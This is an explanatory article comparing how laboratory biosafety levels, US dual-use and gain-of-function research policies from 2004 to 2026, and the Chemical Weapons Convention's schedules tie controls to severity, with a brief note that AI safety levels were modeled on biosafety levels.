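# How biosafety levels, dual-use research policy and chemical schedules match controls to severity, and what carries over to AI models

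## What does it mean to match safety requirements to severity?

Tiered safety regulation sorts dangerous things into classes, or tiers, and sets stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. Everything in a tier is subject to the same controls, such as protective equipment, inspections or an outright ban. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) states the aim, which is that safety measures should be "commensurate with the risk" and should hinder legitimate research as little as possible.

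Laboratory biosafety levels, US policy on dual-use biology and the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention all match safety requirements to severity. They differ in who runs them, who must follow them and what kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

### Three regimes

Biosafety levels (BSLs), numbered 1 to 4, are sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. Each level adds to the recommendations of the level below, according to the American Biological Safety Association's guide, *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the levels in a handbook that first appeared in 1984. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the handbook as advisory but acknowledges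 that some people use it as regulation. Paul Meechan, one of its editors, notes in the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* that other countries have based regulations on it. Rose Hadshar's 2023 survey of biosafety standards for Arb Research found that most US standards in the field are voluntary. The exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. Biosafety levels guard mainly against accidents. Protection against theft and misuse is called biosecurity, and it has a separate chapter in the main international guide, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020).

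Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The US government stated in the Federal Register (2014) that the researchers are doing nothing wrong and that the worry is what others might do with the knowledge or products. The current rules are in the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. The administration released the policy on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which is broadly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could do serious damage to society. Federal funding agencies run the scheme, and a single independent body reviews projects that might count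 as DGOF.

Under the policy, an institution that takes federal life-science funding must screen all its life-science research, and a breach can make it ineligible for such funding for up to five years. The government only encourages institutions that take no federal money to do the same, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. The 2026 policy covers accidents as well as the misuse that the 2012 rules aimed at, since the harms it describes include the uncontrolled spread of an agent and an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to release.

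The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, implements it. The treaty's three schedules list toxic chemicals and their precursors, and each schedule has its own limits, declarations and inspections. Governments pass these duties on to companies. For example, under the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance, a British site that expects to produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare it in advance.

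The treaty guards against deliberate harm, and its prohibition extends well beyond the chemicals on its schedules. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, listed or not, is a weapon if someone holds it for a prohibited purpose. The schedules serve only to identify chemicals for declaration and inspection, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they do not define chemical weapons.

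The comparison with AI came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after biosafety levels and "modeled loosely" on them, with safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

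### What to sort, by which trigger, under which controls

Designers of a tiered regime decide what to sort, such as biological agents, experiments, chemicals or AI models. They then choose a trigger, which is the test that places something in a tier, and decide how strict each tier's controls should be.

| Regime | What it sorts | Trigger | What a higher tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Laboratory work with a biological agent | An assessment of the agent, the procedure and the staff | Stricter practices, more protective equipment, special building features |
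| US dual-use policy, 2012 | Research projects | One of 15 listed agents, together with one of seven listed effects | A risk review and a mitigation plan, with loss of funding as a last resort |
| US policy, 2026 | Research projects | An expected outcome, with any harmful biological agent | Independent review before funding, or no federal funding at all |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals | A place on a schedule, often combined with a quantity | Tighter limits, more declarations and inspections |
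| Anthropic's ASLs, 2023 | AI models | A capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability | Stronger security for the model and stricter conditions on its release |

The choices are independent, so a reform can change one and leave another alone. The US Government's 2026 policy keeps the seven effects from its 2012 policy, such as making an agent easier to transmit, almost word for word, but drops the list of 15 agents. The government describes this as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and it changes the trigger. The 2026 policy also changes the strictness, by replacing a mitigation plan with a funding ban for the most dangerous work. Someone could reasonably welcome the wider trigger and think the ban too harsh, or the reverse.

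When a list of agents triggers the controls, anyone can check a name against it, and two people who check will usually agree. But the list covers only what its writers thought of. A trigger based on expected outcomes can catch an unlisted agent, but it requires researchers to predict results and reviewers to judge those predictions. Hadshar found that biosafety has moved partway from prescriptive lists towards risk assessments.

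### Hazard and risk

Much of the argument about triggers depends on the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is the harm something could do without controls. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm in a given use, with controls in place.

WHO uses cigarette smoke to show how the same hazard can pose very different risks. Smoke can cause anything from mild nausea to cancer. The person smoking is most likely to breathe it in, someone nearby is less likely to, and someone in a smoke-free area or wearing respiratory protection is least likely to. How badly it harms them depends on how often and how long they are exposed, and on how susceptible they are.

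The same reasoning applies in a laboratory. In WHO's example, a sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO calls the risk of a procedure without any controls its initial risk, and the risk that remains after controls its residual risk. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the laboratory has to add controls or stop the work.

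A regime that sorts by hazard alone treats a sealed vial of a pathogen and an open culture of it alike. WHO concluded that its own earlier manuals had encouraged something close to this. They classified pathogens by risk group, based on the disease an agent causes, how it spreads and whether treatment exists, and laboratories by biosafety level. Readers came to believe that an agent's risk group directly determined the laboratory's biosafety level. WHO now calls that a misconception, because the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people carrying it out.

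Sorting by hazard has a practical advantage because one committee can rank a pathogen once for everybody. Risk has to be assessed laboratory by laboratory, and WHO accepts that the resulting controls may vary considerably between institutions or countries. Someone who wants uniform, easily checked rules therefore has a reason to accept hazard as the measure, even though it is cruder than risk.

### Three kinds of error

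Under-classification means placing something in a tier whose controls are too weak, or leaving it out of the tiers. Hadshar gives the example that, as of 2023, a rich person in the United States could lawfully build pathogenic flu in a basement, provided the purpose was peaceful. The remedy is to move the item to a stricter tier or widen the criteria that trigger controls to include it. Better training in laboratories that the rules already cover would not fix such an omission.

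How much an omission from the tiers matters depends on whether a broader rule covers what they leave out. A chemical missing from the schedules is not subject to routine declaration and inspection, but using it as a weapon is still illegal under the general purpose criterion. The 2026 US policy itself has no equivalent rule for privately funded research.

Over-classification is the opposite mistake, with controls stricter than the risk warrants. When scientists first learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they paused the work, and in 1976 NIH issued guidelines for it. The research turned out not to be particularly risky, and NIH gradually loosened the guidelines, as the scientists behind them had intended. Over-classification is best corrected this way, by moving the item to a lower level or exempting the uses that turn out to be safe.

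A control failure is harm or exposure that occurs even though the tier was right, because the controls did not work or nobody applied them. Control failures are common in laboratories. WHO cites a review of recent laboratory-associated infections which found that human factors caused most of them, rather than malfunctions of engineered safeguards. The contributing causes included missing or misused protective equipment, needlestick injuries, a lack of written procedures and poorly trained staff. WHO says a laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". If the agent were moved up a tier, that worker could still make the same mistake. Training, supervision, maintenance and enforcement are more likely to help.

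It is not always obvious which error has occurred. WHO's list of causes also includes "inadequate or ignored risk assessments", which can cover both. If staff ignored a sound assessment, the controls failed, but an inadequate assessment may have assigned the work to too low a level, which is under-classification. An investigator who looks only at the resulting infection could easily recommend the wrong fix.

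The errors also differ in how visible they are. A control failure often leaves an incident to investigate. Under-classification can go unnoticed for years if nothing goes wrong. Over-classification mostly prevents experiments and delays products, and these losses are harder to see, so the pressure to correct it is probably weaker.

### Why a regime may err on the strict side

Suppose a regulator has to place a newly discovered agent in one of two tiers and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. All the numbers in this example are invented. A dangerous agent in the lower tier would do $100 million of harm. The higher tier would prevent all of that harm but cost an extra $2 million in equipment and delay, whether or not the agent is dangerous.

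- Lower tier: 10% × $100 million = $10 million in expected harm.
- Higher tier: $2 million in extra costs, and no harm.

The higher tier is the better choice, even though the agent is probably harmless. Stricter controls are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is greater than the burden of the controls divided by the harm they would prevent. In this example, that threshold is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%.

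A regulator who follows this rule with many similar agents will over-classify nine out of ten of them. A long record of over-classification may therefore result from a sensible policy if under-classifying an agent does far more harm than over-classifying it, so the record alone is not evidence of bad judgement.

Existing regimes also lean toward caution. When data on a new agent are lacking, WHO advises laboratories to handle all specimens as potentially infectious. Under the 2026 US Government policy, a project "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This sets a low probability threshold in words. Experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen, though outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. To catch under-classification, the independent review body may also audit up to 25%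 of the cases in which researchers declared that their project did not qualify.

The stricter tier is not always the better choice, however. If the higher tier cost $20 million instead of $2 million, the lower tier would be better. Strict controls may also have drawbacks that are hard to see, such as prolonging some of the danger that justified them. Hadshar cites a 2010 argument by Casadevall and Relman that an agent without a vaccine or treatment is more likely to go on the US list of select agents, and that the burden of listing may then slow the research that would produce one.

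With a perfect test, the regulator would pay for the higher tier only in the one case in ten that needed it, for an expected cost of $200,000. The test would therefore be worth up to $1.8 million. Starting in the strict tier, studying the case promptly and moving it down if the results warrant it can therefore be better than leaving it there without review.

Finally, the calculation assumed that the stricter controls work. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the higher tier would cost $2 million and still leave $9 million of expected harm, and that $11 million total is worse than the lower tier's $10 million. A biorisk expert told Hadshar that there often isn't good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk, so regulators may also have to guess how much harm the controls prevent.

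## How is a biosafety level chosen, and what does it require?

Risk groups, which rank pathogens, and biosafety levels (BSLs), which rank laboratory controls, both run from 1 to 4. People often confuse the two, partly because the numbers tend to match. In its risk assessment guide, Stony Brook University cites a Risk Group 2 agent that staff handle at BSL-2, but adds that staff can work safely with some Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2 under certain conditions.

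### How risk groups rank pathogens

NIH defines four risk groups in its guidelines for research on recombinant DNA and rates risk to the individual separately from risk to the community.

| Risk group | Disease in humans | Prevention or treatment | Risk to the individual | Risk to the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in healthy adults | Not needed | Little or none | Minimal |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Moderate | Low |
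| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | High | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | High | High |

Agents in Groups 3 and 4 can kill, and they pose a high risk to the person infected. Unlike Group 3 agents, Group 4 agents usually have no available treatment and also pose a high risk to the community.

Risk group definitions depend on whom the ranking is meant to protect. NIH's Risk Group 1 covers agents that do not make healthy adults ill, though they might still harm someone with a weakened immune system. It also includes a list of common viruses that cause disease in animals. According to a comparison by North Dakota State University, the third edition of WHO's manual reserved Risk Group 1 for microorganisms unlikely to cause disease in humans or animals. The same animal virus could therefore belong to different groups under the two systems.

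### What each biosafety level adds

ABSA summarises the requirements for each level in the current, sixth edition of the CDC and NIH handbook.

BSL-1 is for well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Most of the requirements are good habits, such as washing hands, wearing gloves, keeping food and drink out of the laboratory, taking care with sharp objects, and decontaminating work surfaces and infectious waste. Staff are also expected to identify any medical condition that makes them more prone to infection. The building needs few special features. The laboratory may even be open to general building traffic, according to Oregon State University's *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026).

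BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. Staff need specific training in handling pathogens, with annual updates, and their supervisors must have experience with infectious agents. The laboratory restricts access during work, tells visitors about the hazards and runs an occupational health programme. The most important new equipment is the biosafety cabinet, which staff use for any procedure that may create a splash or an aerosol (tiny airborne droplets or particles).

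A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workstation that draws air away from the worker and filters it. According to CDC's *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards*, the filters in most cabinets remove at least 99.99% of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, the size most likely to get through. The front of the cabinet is the weaker point. In the Class II design, which protects both the worker and the sample, a curtain of moving air forms part of the barrier there. A rapid or sweeping arm movement can disturb the curtain and let contaminated air into the room, so containment depends on the user's technique. Trained staff must also test the cabinet at least once a year.

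BSL-3 is for agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Staff open containers of live agent only inside a cabinet, and they wear solid-front gowns or coveralls, with respiratory protection if needed. The building provides a second barrier. Two self-closing doors in a row separate the laboratory from the corridor, and the ventilation draws air inwards so contaminated air does not drift out. The laboratory must also test the facility's performance every year.

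BSL-4 is for exotic agents that pose a high risk of airborne infection and cause often fatal diseases that have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. Staff change their clothes before entering through airlocks, and shower on the way out. They may wear full-body suits with their own air supply. These suits are kept at a higher pressure than the room so that air flows out if one tears. The walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell with its own ventilation system. Staff inspect the essential containment and life-support systems daily and decontaminate all waste before it leaves.

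The same Class II cabinet can be used at several levels. CDC accepts it even for organisms that require BSL-4, if the worker wears a pressurised suit in a BSL-4 laboratory. Many of the extra requirements at higher levels therefore protect people if the cabinet fails or someone misuses it. At BSL-2, a worker could breathe in air that escapes from the cabinet, and the room may have no special airflow to contain it. At BSL-3, the ventilation should at least keep that air out of the corridor. At BSL-4, the suit also protects the worker.

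### How a laboratory chooses a level

The handbook does not contain a complete table that assigns every experiment to a level. In its foreword, CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the core principle and says that no single document could identify every combination of risks and precautions. The laboratory has to assess its own work instead. Stony Brook University sets out the process in six steps:

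1. Identify the hazards of the agent, starting with its risk group. The assessor also considers how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect someone and which hosts it can infect.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure. These increase when the work creates aerosols, involves sharp objects or animals, or requires large or concentrated volumes.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any additional precautions.
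4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that the staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the controls if necessary.

Depending on the procedure, the biosafety level can be higher or lower than the agent's risk group. University of Montana's *Appendix C* lists production work with Risk Group 1 agents under BSL-2. The handbook also recommends different levels for different tasks with the same agent. For *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, it recommends BSL-3 for most handling of contaminated samples, but BSL-2 is enough for starting cultures from clinical samples that might contain it.

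A laboratory can also take its practices from one level and its facilities from another. ABSA notes that BSL-2 containment with BSL-3 practices may be suitable for some strains of *Chlamydia psittaci*, a bacterium that people usually catch from birds. Combining levels is useful because a higher level includes many controls, and a particular job may need only some of them.

Assessors consider staff competence after provisionally choosing a level, because an agent is just as dangerous when an expert handles it, and a more secure building does not make up for a beginner's inability to use a biosafety cabinet. If the staff lack the necessary skills, the laboratory can train them before work starts or add precautions. The fifth edition of the handbook also told assessors to consider the staff's "good habits", as well as their training and technical ability.

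The choice of level depends on the first step, which assumes that the laboratory knows what it is handling, but a hospital laboratory often doesn't know what a patient's sample contains. According to ABSA, the sixth edition's account of *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect animals and people, includes laboratory infections caused by staff mishandling or misclassifying the bacteria. It also warns that automated identification systems can get the species wrong. A laboratory that misidentifies an organism may assess its work carefully and still choose too low a level.

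The fifth edition advised laboratories that lacked information to consider additional safeguards until more data became available. The first laboratories to handle SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, lacked such information.

### How SARS-CoV-2 came to have two levels

In early 2020 the new coronavirus looked dangerous because it spread through the air and had no vaccine or proven treatment. But hospitals urgently needed to test large numbers of patients. If the biosafety level had depended only on the virus, either every diagnostic laboratory would have needed the strict controls suited to growing it, or researchers would have grown it under controls meant for routine tests.

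WHO avoided this problem by setting different requirements for different procedures. Its *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, issued on March 19, 2020, recommended conditions equivalent to BSL-2 for diagnostic work that did not grow the virus, such as sequencing or tests for its genetic material. Staff still had to use a biosafety cabinet or similar device for the initial processing of samples, before inactivating the virus. For work that grew or isolated live virus, the guidance recommended BSL-3 with inward airflow.

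The difference follows from the second step of the risk assessment. A diagnostic test can work on a sample in which the virus is no longer infectious, so the main danger comes early and staff can contain it in a cabinet. Growing the virus increases its amount and concentration, so an accident could expose people to a much larger dose. CDC guidance at the time made a similar distinction, referring to BSL-3 laboratories as the places that cultured and isolated the virus.

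CDC has since removed the split. Its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) recommends at least BSL-2 both for diagnostic research and for growing the virus. For work with infected animals, CDC now recommends at least ABSL-2, the animal equivalent of BSL-2. In May 2020, it had added ABSL-3 practices for inoculating animals with the virus.

CDC did not explain in the guidance why it lowered the minimum. A likely reason is that, although the virus was still harmful, vaccines and treatments were available by late 2024 and most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection. A laboratory accident would also have added little to the spread of a virus that was already circulating widely.

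BSL-2 is only a minimum for SARS-CoV-2. CDC tells research laboratories to consider further precautions if they create aerosols, genetically modify the virus or work with large volumes. It also warns against applying the recommendation to other coronaviruses. A laboratory that receives a new coronavirus from an animal has to do a fresh assessment, even if the virus is closely related to SARS-CoV-2.

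### Why a deadlier virus can have a lower level

Untreated HIV eventually kills nearly everyone it infects, whereas most people infected with SARS-CoV-2 survived even before vaccines. But UMass Lowell's *Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2)* lists HIV as an example of a BSL-2 agent, while WHO's 2020 guidance called for BSL-3 to grow SARS-CoV-2. The comparison is not exact, since growing HIV in quantity calls for stricter precautions than handling a patient's blood. It still shows that the levels do not simply rank pathogens by the share of infected people they kill.

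The criteria for choosing a biosafety level in the fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* include disease severity, how easily an agent spreads and the nature of the work. According to UMass Lowell, BSL-2 agents typically infect people through the mouth, broken or punctured skin, or the eyes, nose and other mucous membranes. Gloves, face protection and care with needles can block most of these routes. A worker who pricks a finger usually knows it and can seek treatment at once.

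An airborne infection is harder to prevent and to notice. Stony Brook University reports that aerosols are the suspected cause of up to 80% of all reported laboratory infections, while the other main routes are fairly easy to detect. The figure is uncertain because investigators often infer an aerosol when they cannot find a splash or an injury. Everyone in a room may inhale an agent without realising it. A worker's care with needles does not protect colleagues from contaminated air, so BSL-3 adds controlled airflow to the building.

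The choice of level also depends on whether the disease can be prevented or treated. A vaccine protects workers against hepatitis B, and drugs can prevent HIV infection after an exposure or control it for decades. Without these protections, the same accident would do more harm. The right level can therefore change when medicine improves, even if the pathogen stays the same.

A scale based only on lethality would be easier to explain, but labs would spend money on the wrong controls. It could require expensive ventilation for a virus that spreads mainly through blood, and too little protection against a less deadly virus that could spread from one worker to a city.

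### Why WHO moved away from numbered levels

In 2020 WHO dropped the four numbered levels from its guidance. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* has three categories of controls instead:

- Core requirements apply to every laboratory that works with biological agents, even when the risk is minimal. They cover matters such as good working practice, training, facility design, waste, protective equipment and emergency response.
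- Heightened control measures are additions for work whose risk remains unacceptable under the core requirements alone.
- Maximum containment measures are highly detailed and strict, and WHO intends them for work that poses a very high risk to staff, the community or the environment.

These three categories still become stricter as the risk increases, but laboratories now choose their controls differently. Under the old system, a laboratory that needed more than BSL-2 would normally look to BSL-3, a standard package of practices, equipment and building features. Under the new one, it starts with the core requirements, assesses the remaining risk, and selects additional measures to reduce it. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that buildings follow the same principle, with core design features required in every laboratory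 and further features depending on the risk assessment.

Suppose a small hospital laboratory finds that one step in a test creates aerosols, while the rest of its work is low-risk. It might buy a biosafety cabinet for that step and train staff to use it, without rebuilding the room's ventilation. If it had to choose between two complete packages of controls, it might spend far more than necessary or give up the test.

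WHO's first reason for the change was the misconception that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. A warning might not have corrected this, because people tend to match two scales that use the same four numbers. Removing the numbers from one scale makes them harder to match.

Cost was another reason. When it announced the new manual, WHO argued that flexibility lets laboratories choose a feasible and effective combination of measures and so make better use of limited resources. This matters most in poorer countries, where an unnecessary ventilation system may use up money needed for training or maintenance. An advanced facility may also be less safe than a simpler one that works if the laboratory cannot afford to maintain it.

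No single biosafety level could have described all work with the COVID-19 virus, which WHO offered as an example of how widely the controls for one virus can vary. People ran rapid tests outside laboratories, ordinary diagnostic laboratories ran standard genetic tests, and isolating the virus required heightened controls.

WHO later rewrote its COVID-19 guidance in the new terms. For diagnostic work, it replaced its recommendation of conditions equivalent to BSL-2 with the core requirements plus a suitable selection of heightened control measures, "as informed by the local risk assessment". It continued to treat work with large volumes or high concentrations of live virus separately. Laboratories have more flexibility under the newer wording, but they also have more to decide.

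### The case for keeping the numbers

A numbered level is useful shorthand for a set of requirements. An architect designing a BSL-3 laboratory knows that it needs two sets of self-closing doors and inward airflow. An inspector knows what to look for, and a scientist who moves to another BSL-3 laboratory can expect familiar rules. "Heightened control measures" is less informative because two laboratories in that category may have chosen different measures, and an outsider must read each laboratory's risk assessment to find out which.

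WHO itself relied on the numbered levels in March 2020, when laboratories around the world needed instructions quickly. This is weak evidence that WHO preferred them, since it had not yet published the new manual. But it shows that they are useful in an emergency, when each laboratory may have little time to work out its own combination of controls.

Risk assessment also takes expertise. The laboratories that would benefit most from cheaper, more flexible controls may be the least likely to employ a biosafety specialist. WHO has published risk assessment templates and four completed examples, according to ABSA International. These make the task easier, but users still have to judge how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do.

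The institution that assesses the risk also often has a conflict of interest. It has to pay for the controls, so it has a reason to conclude that cheap ones are sufficient. A fixed minimum makes that conclusion harder to reach. If CDC recommends at least BSL-3 for a procedure, a laboratory that wants to use BSL-2 has to justify a visible departure from the recommendation. Without a recommended minimum, the laboratory might record the same decision in a few lines of an internal document.

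CDC and NIH have kept the four numbered levels but made risk assessment central to choosing among them, so the agent alone does not determine the controls. For SARS-CoV-2, for example, CDC currently sets BSL-2 as the minimum and expects each laboratory to add precautions for its particular procedures. The main disadvantage is that a laboratory may treat the minimum as sufficient and skip the assessment. WHO's system makes that mistake less tempting, but its controls are harder for an outsider to check.

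## How has US policy decided which biology experiments need extra review?

A biosafety level sets out how a laboratory should contain an experiment. In the United States, a separate series of policies covers whether anyone outside the laboratory should review the experiment first and whether the government should fund it. The series began with an advisory report in 2004 and reached a funding ban in 2026. Policymakers have worried about much the same harmful outcomes throughout, but they have changed their minds about whether the agent should matter too and how bad the consequences must be for the policies to apply.

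### Seven experiments, then fifteen agents

In 2004 a National Research Council committee published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee recommended extra review for seven "experiments of concern". It defined them by what they would achieve and named no pathogens, so the test could apply to any microbe. A federal advisory board built on the report and helped formalise the label "dual-use research of concern", according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

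The government's first DURC policy came in March 2012, during an argument over two NIH-funded studies of how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air. Research counted as DURC only if it met all of these conditions:

- It used one of 15 listed agents and toxins. They include the agents of anthrax, plague and smallpox, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu, botulinum toxin and two livestock viruses.
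- It produced one of seven effects, aimed to, or could reasonably be expected to.
- Someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

The seven effects overlap heavily with the committee's seven experiments.

| Experiments of concern, 2004 | Effects in the 2012 policy |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine |
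| Confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Confer resistance to useful prevention or treatment, or help the agent evade detection |
| Help an agent evade diagnosis or detection | Covered by the effect above |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the agent's harmful consequences |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase the agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to spread |
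| Alter the range of hosts it infects | Alter the hosts or tissues it infects |
| Enable someone to weaponise an agent or toxin | No direct equivalent |
| No direct equivalent | Make a host population more susceptible |
| No direct equivalent | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies searched their own portfolios for dual-use research of concern (DURC). A companion policy in 2014 kept the same criteria but had research institutions do the initial review. The lead scientist had to flag work with a listed agent, and a committee at the institution then decided whether it was DURC.

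The policy was narrow because a project had to meet every condition. It did not cover experiments that made an unlisted virus far more transmissible, and the list included no coronaviruses.

### Pandemic potential as a trigger

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for research likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it believed the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

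The pause still depended on a very short list. The White House guidance that followed in January 2017 instead defined a type of pathogen. A "potential pandemic pathogen" had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. It was "enhanced" if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, so natural strains did not count. If researchers could be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the funding department had to review the project before funding it. Surveillance and vaccine production did not trigger this review.

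The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, adopted a framework for these reviews in December 2017. The Congressional Research Service reports that no other agency did so. The new test could cover a virus that nobody had thought to list, but applying it required someone to predict how an altered virus would behave in people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New pathogen research rules* (2018) refers readers to a critique by Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, whose headline called the result "gain of function, loss of clarity."

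### The two categories of 2024

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and pandemic policies into one, with two categories.

Category 1 expanded DURC. It replaced the list of 15 agents with everything on the federal select agent list, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and many in Risk Group 3. A project also had to be reasonably likely to produce one of nine outcomes, which were mostly the 2012 effects broken into smaller parts. Reviewers still had to judge the potential for misuse. The institution and the funding agency shared oversight.

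Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever agent the researchers started from. A qualifying pathogen had to be likely to spread uncontrollably and to cause "moderate to severe disease", a lower bar than the high virulence required in 2017. The experiment had to make it more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading existing immunity, enough that it might threaten public health, health systems or national security. Recreating an extinct pandemic pathogen also counted. The funding agency's parent department could also have to review these projects.

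The new rules covered more studies than the old ones but were narrower than a proposal made the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that he would give the policy an A minus. He called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance.

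The people who had to apply the policy were more critical of it. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but found its text long, repetitive and vague about key terms. One participant said that some of them "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited people through professional networks, so the sample was not random, but other groups had similar complaints. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, joined the biosafety association ABSA and the university group COGR in asking NIH for missing compliance documents and a named contact for questions.

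Lipsitch and the officers may both have been right, because a policy can draw a better boundary than its predecessor and still give a university too little help in deciding which projects fall inside it. The officers had little time to find out, because President Trump ordered the policy's replacement in May 2025, just as it was due to take effect.

### The trigger in the 2026 policy

The policy of July 20, 2026 has no agent list. The US Government defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things, or damage food, water, equipment or natural resources. Research with such an agent is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) if it meets two conditions:

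- It seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one.
- It "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

The outcomes in the 2026 policy are the seven effects from the 2012 policy, with a few edits that widen them. The 2012 policy counted disrupting immunity only if the work had no clinical or agricultural justification, and recreating an extinct agent only if the agent was on its list. The 2026 policy drops both limits. It also specifies that enhancing harmful consequences includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

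Because the outcomes are so broad and there is no list, the consequences test has to exclude most ordinary microbiology. Consequences are significant if they do substantial damage to a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects in several areas can together count as significant. The policy does not set a minimum number of cases or sum of money.

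Federal agencies may not fund DGOF research. Research counts as "potential DGOF" if it "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent review body has confirmed that it is not DGOF.

When a project could have serious consequences, the government's treatment of it depends on how likely those consequences are. If experts consider them highly unlikely, the project needs no special review. It goes to the review body if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" and cannot receive federal money if there is a "substantial risk". The policy does not define the boundary between those two levels.

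The policy is also unclear about how to treat benefits. It opens with the claim that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and it bans DGOF on that basis. But a footnote to the definition includes an instruction to weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the negative consequences. A university could read this as a possible exemption for a vaccine project that meets one of the seven outcomes, or as a general remark that doesn't affect what is banned.

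### Attestation, review and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must confirm the attestation. The funding agency reviews it and can identify cases that both the scientist and the institution missed.

If the scientist thinks the project may qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan for the review body. The plan has to change the experiment so that it cannot become DGOF, and extra containment alone is not enough. Under the 2012 policy, by contrast, a mitigation plan could allow the original experiment to go ahead more safely.

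The review body includes government officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. Members must have no conflicts of interest. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days for urgent cases involving a declared emergency or national security. The funding agency makes the final decision.

Scientists must keep checking their projects after funding begins, because experiments can have unexpected results. If work looks as though it may be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails "to recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. A deliberately false attestation carries the same penalty, so a laboratory could in principle be punished as severely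 for an honest mistake as for lying.

The review body can catch wrong declarations by randomly auditing projects that scientists said did not qualify. If it audits at the maximum permitted rate, a single wrong declaration has a 25% chance of being audited, and a laboratory that makes four has about a 68% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75⁴). Audits therefore deter repeated errors much more than a single one, and they deter both less if the body audits at a lower rate.

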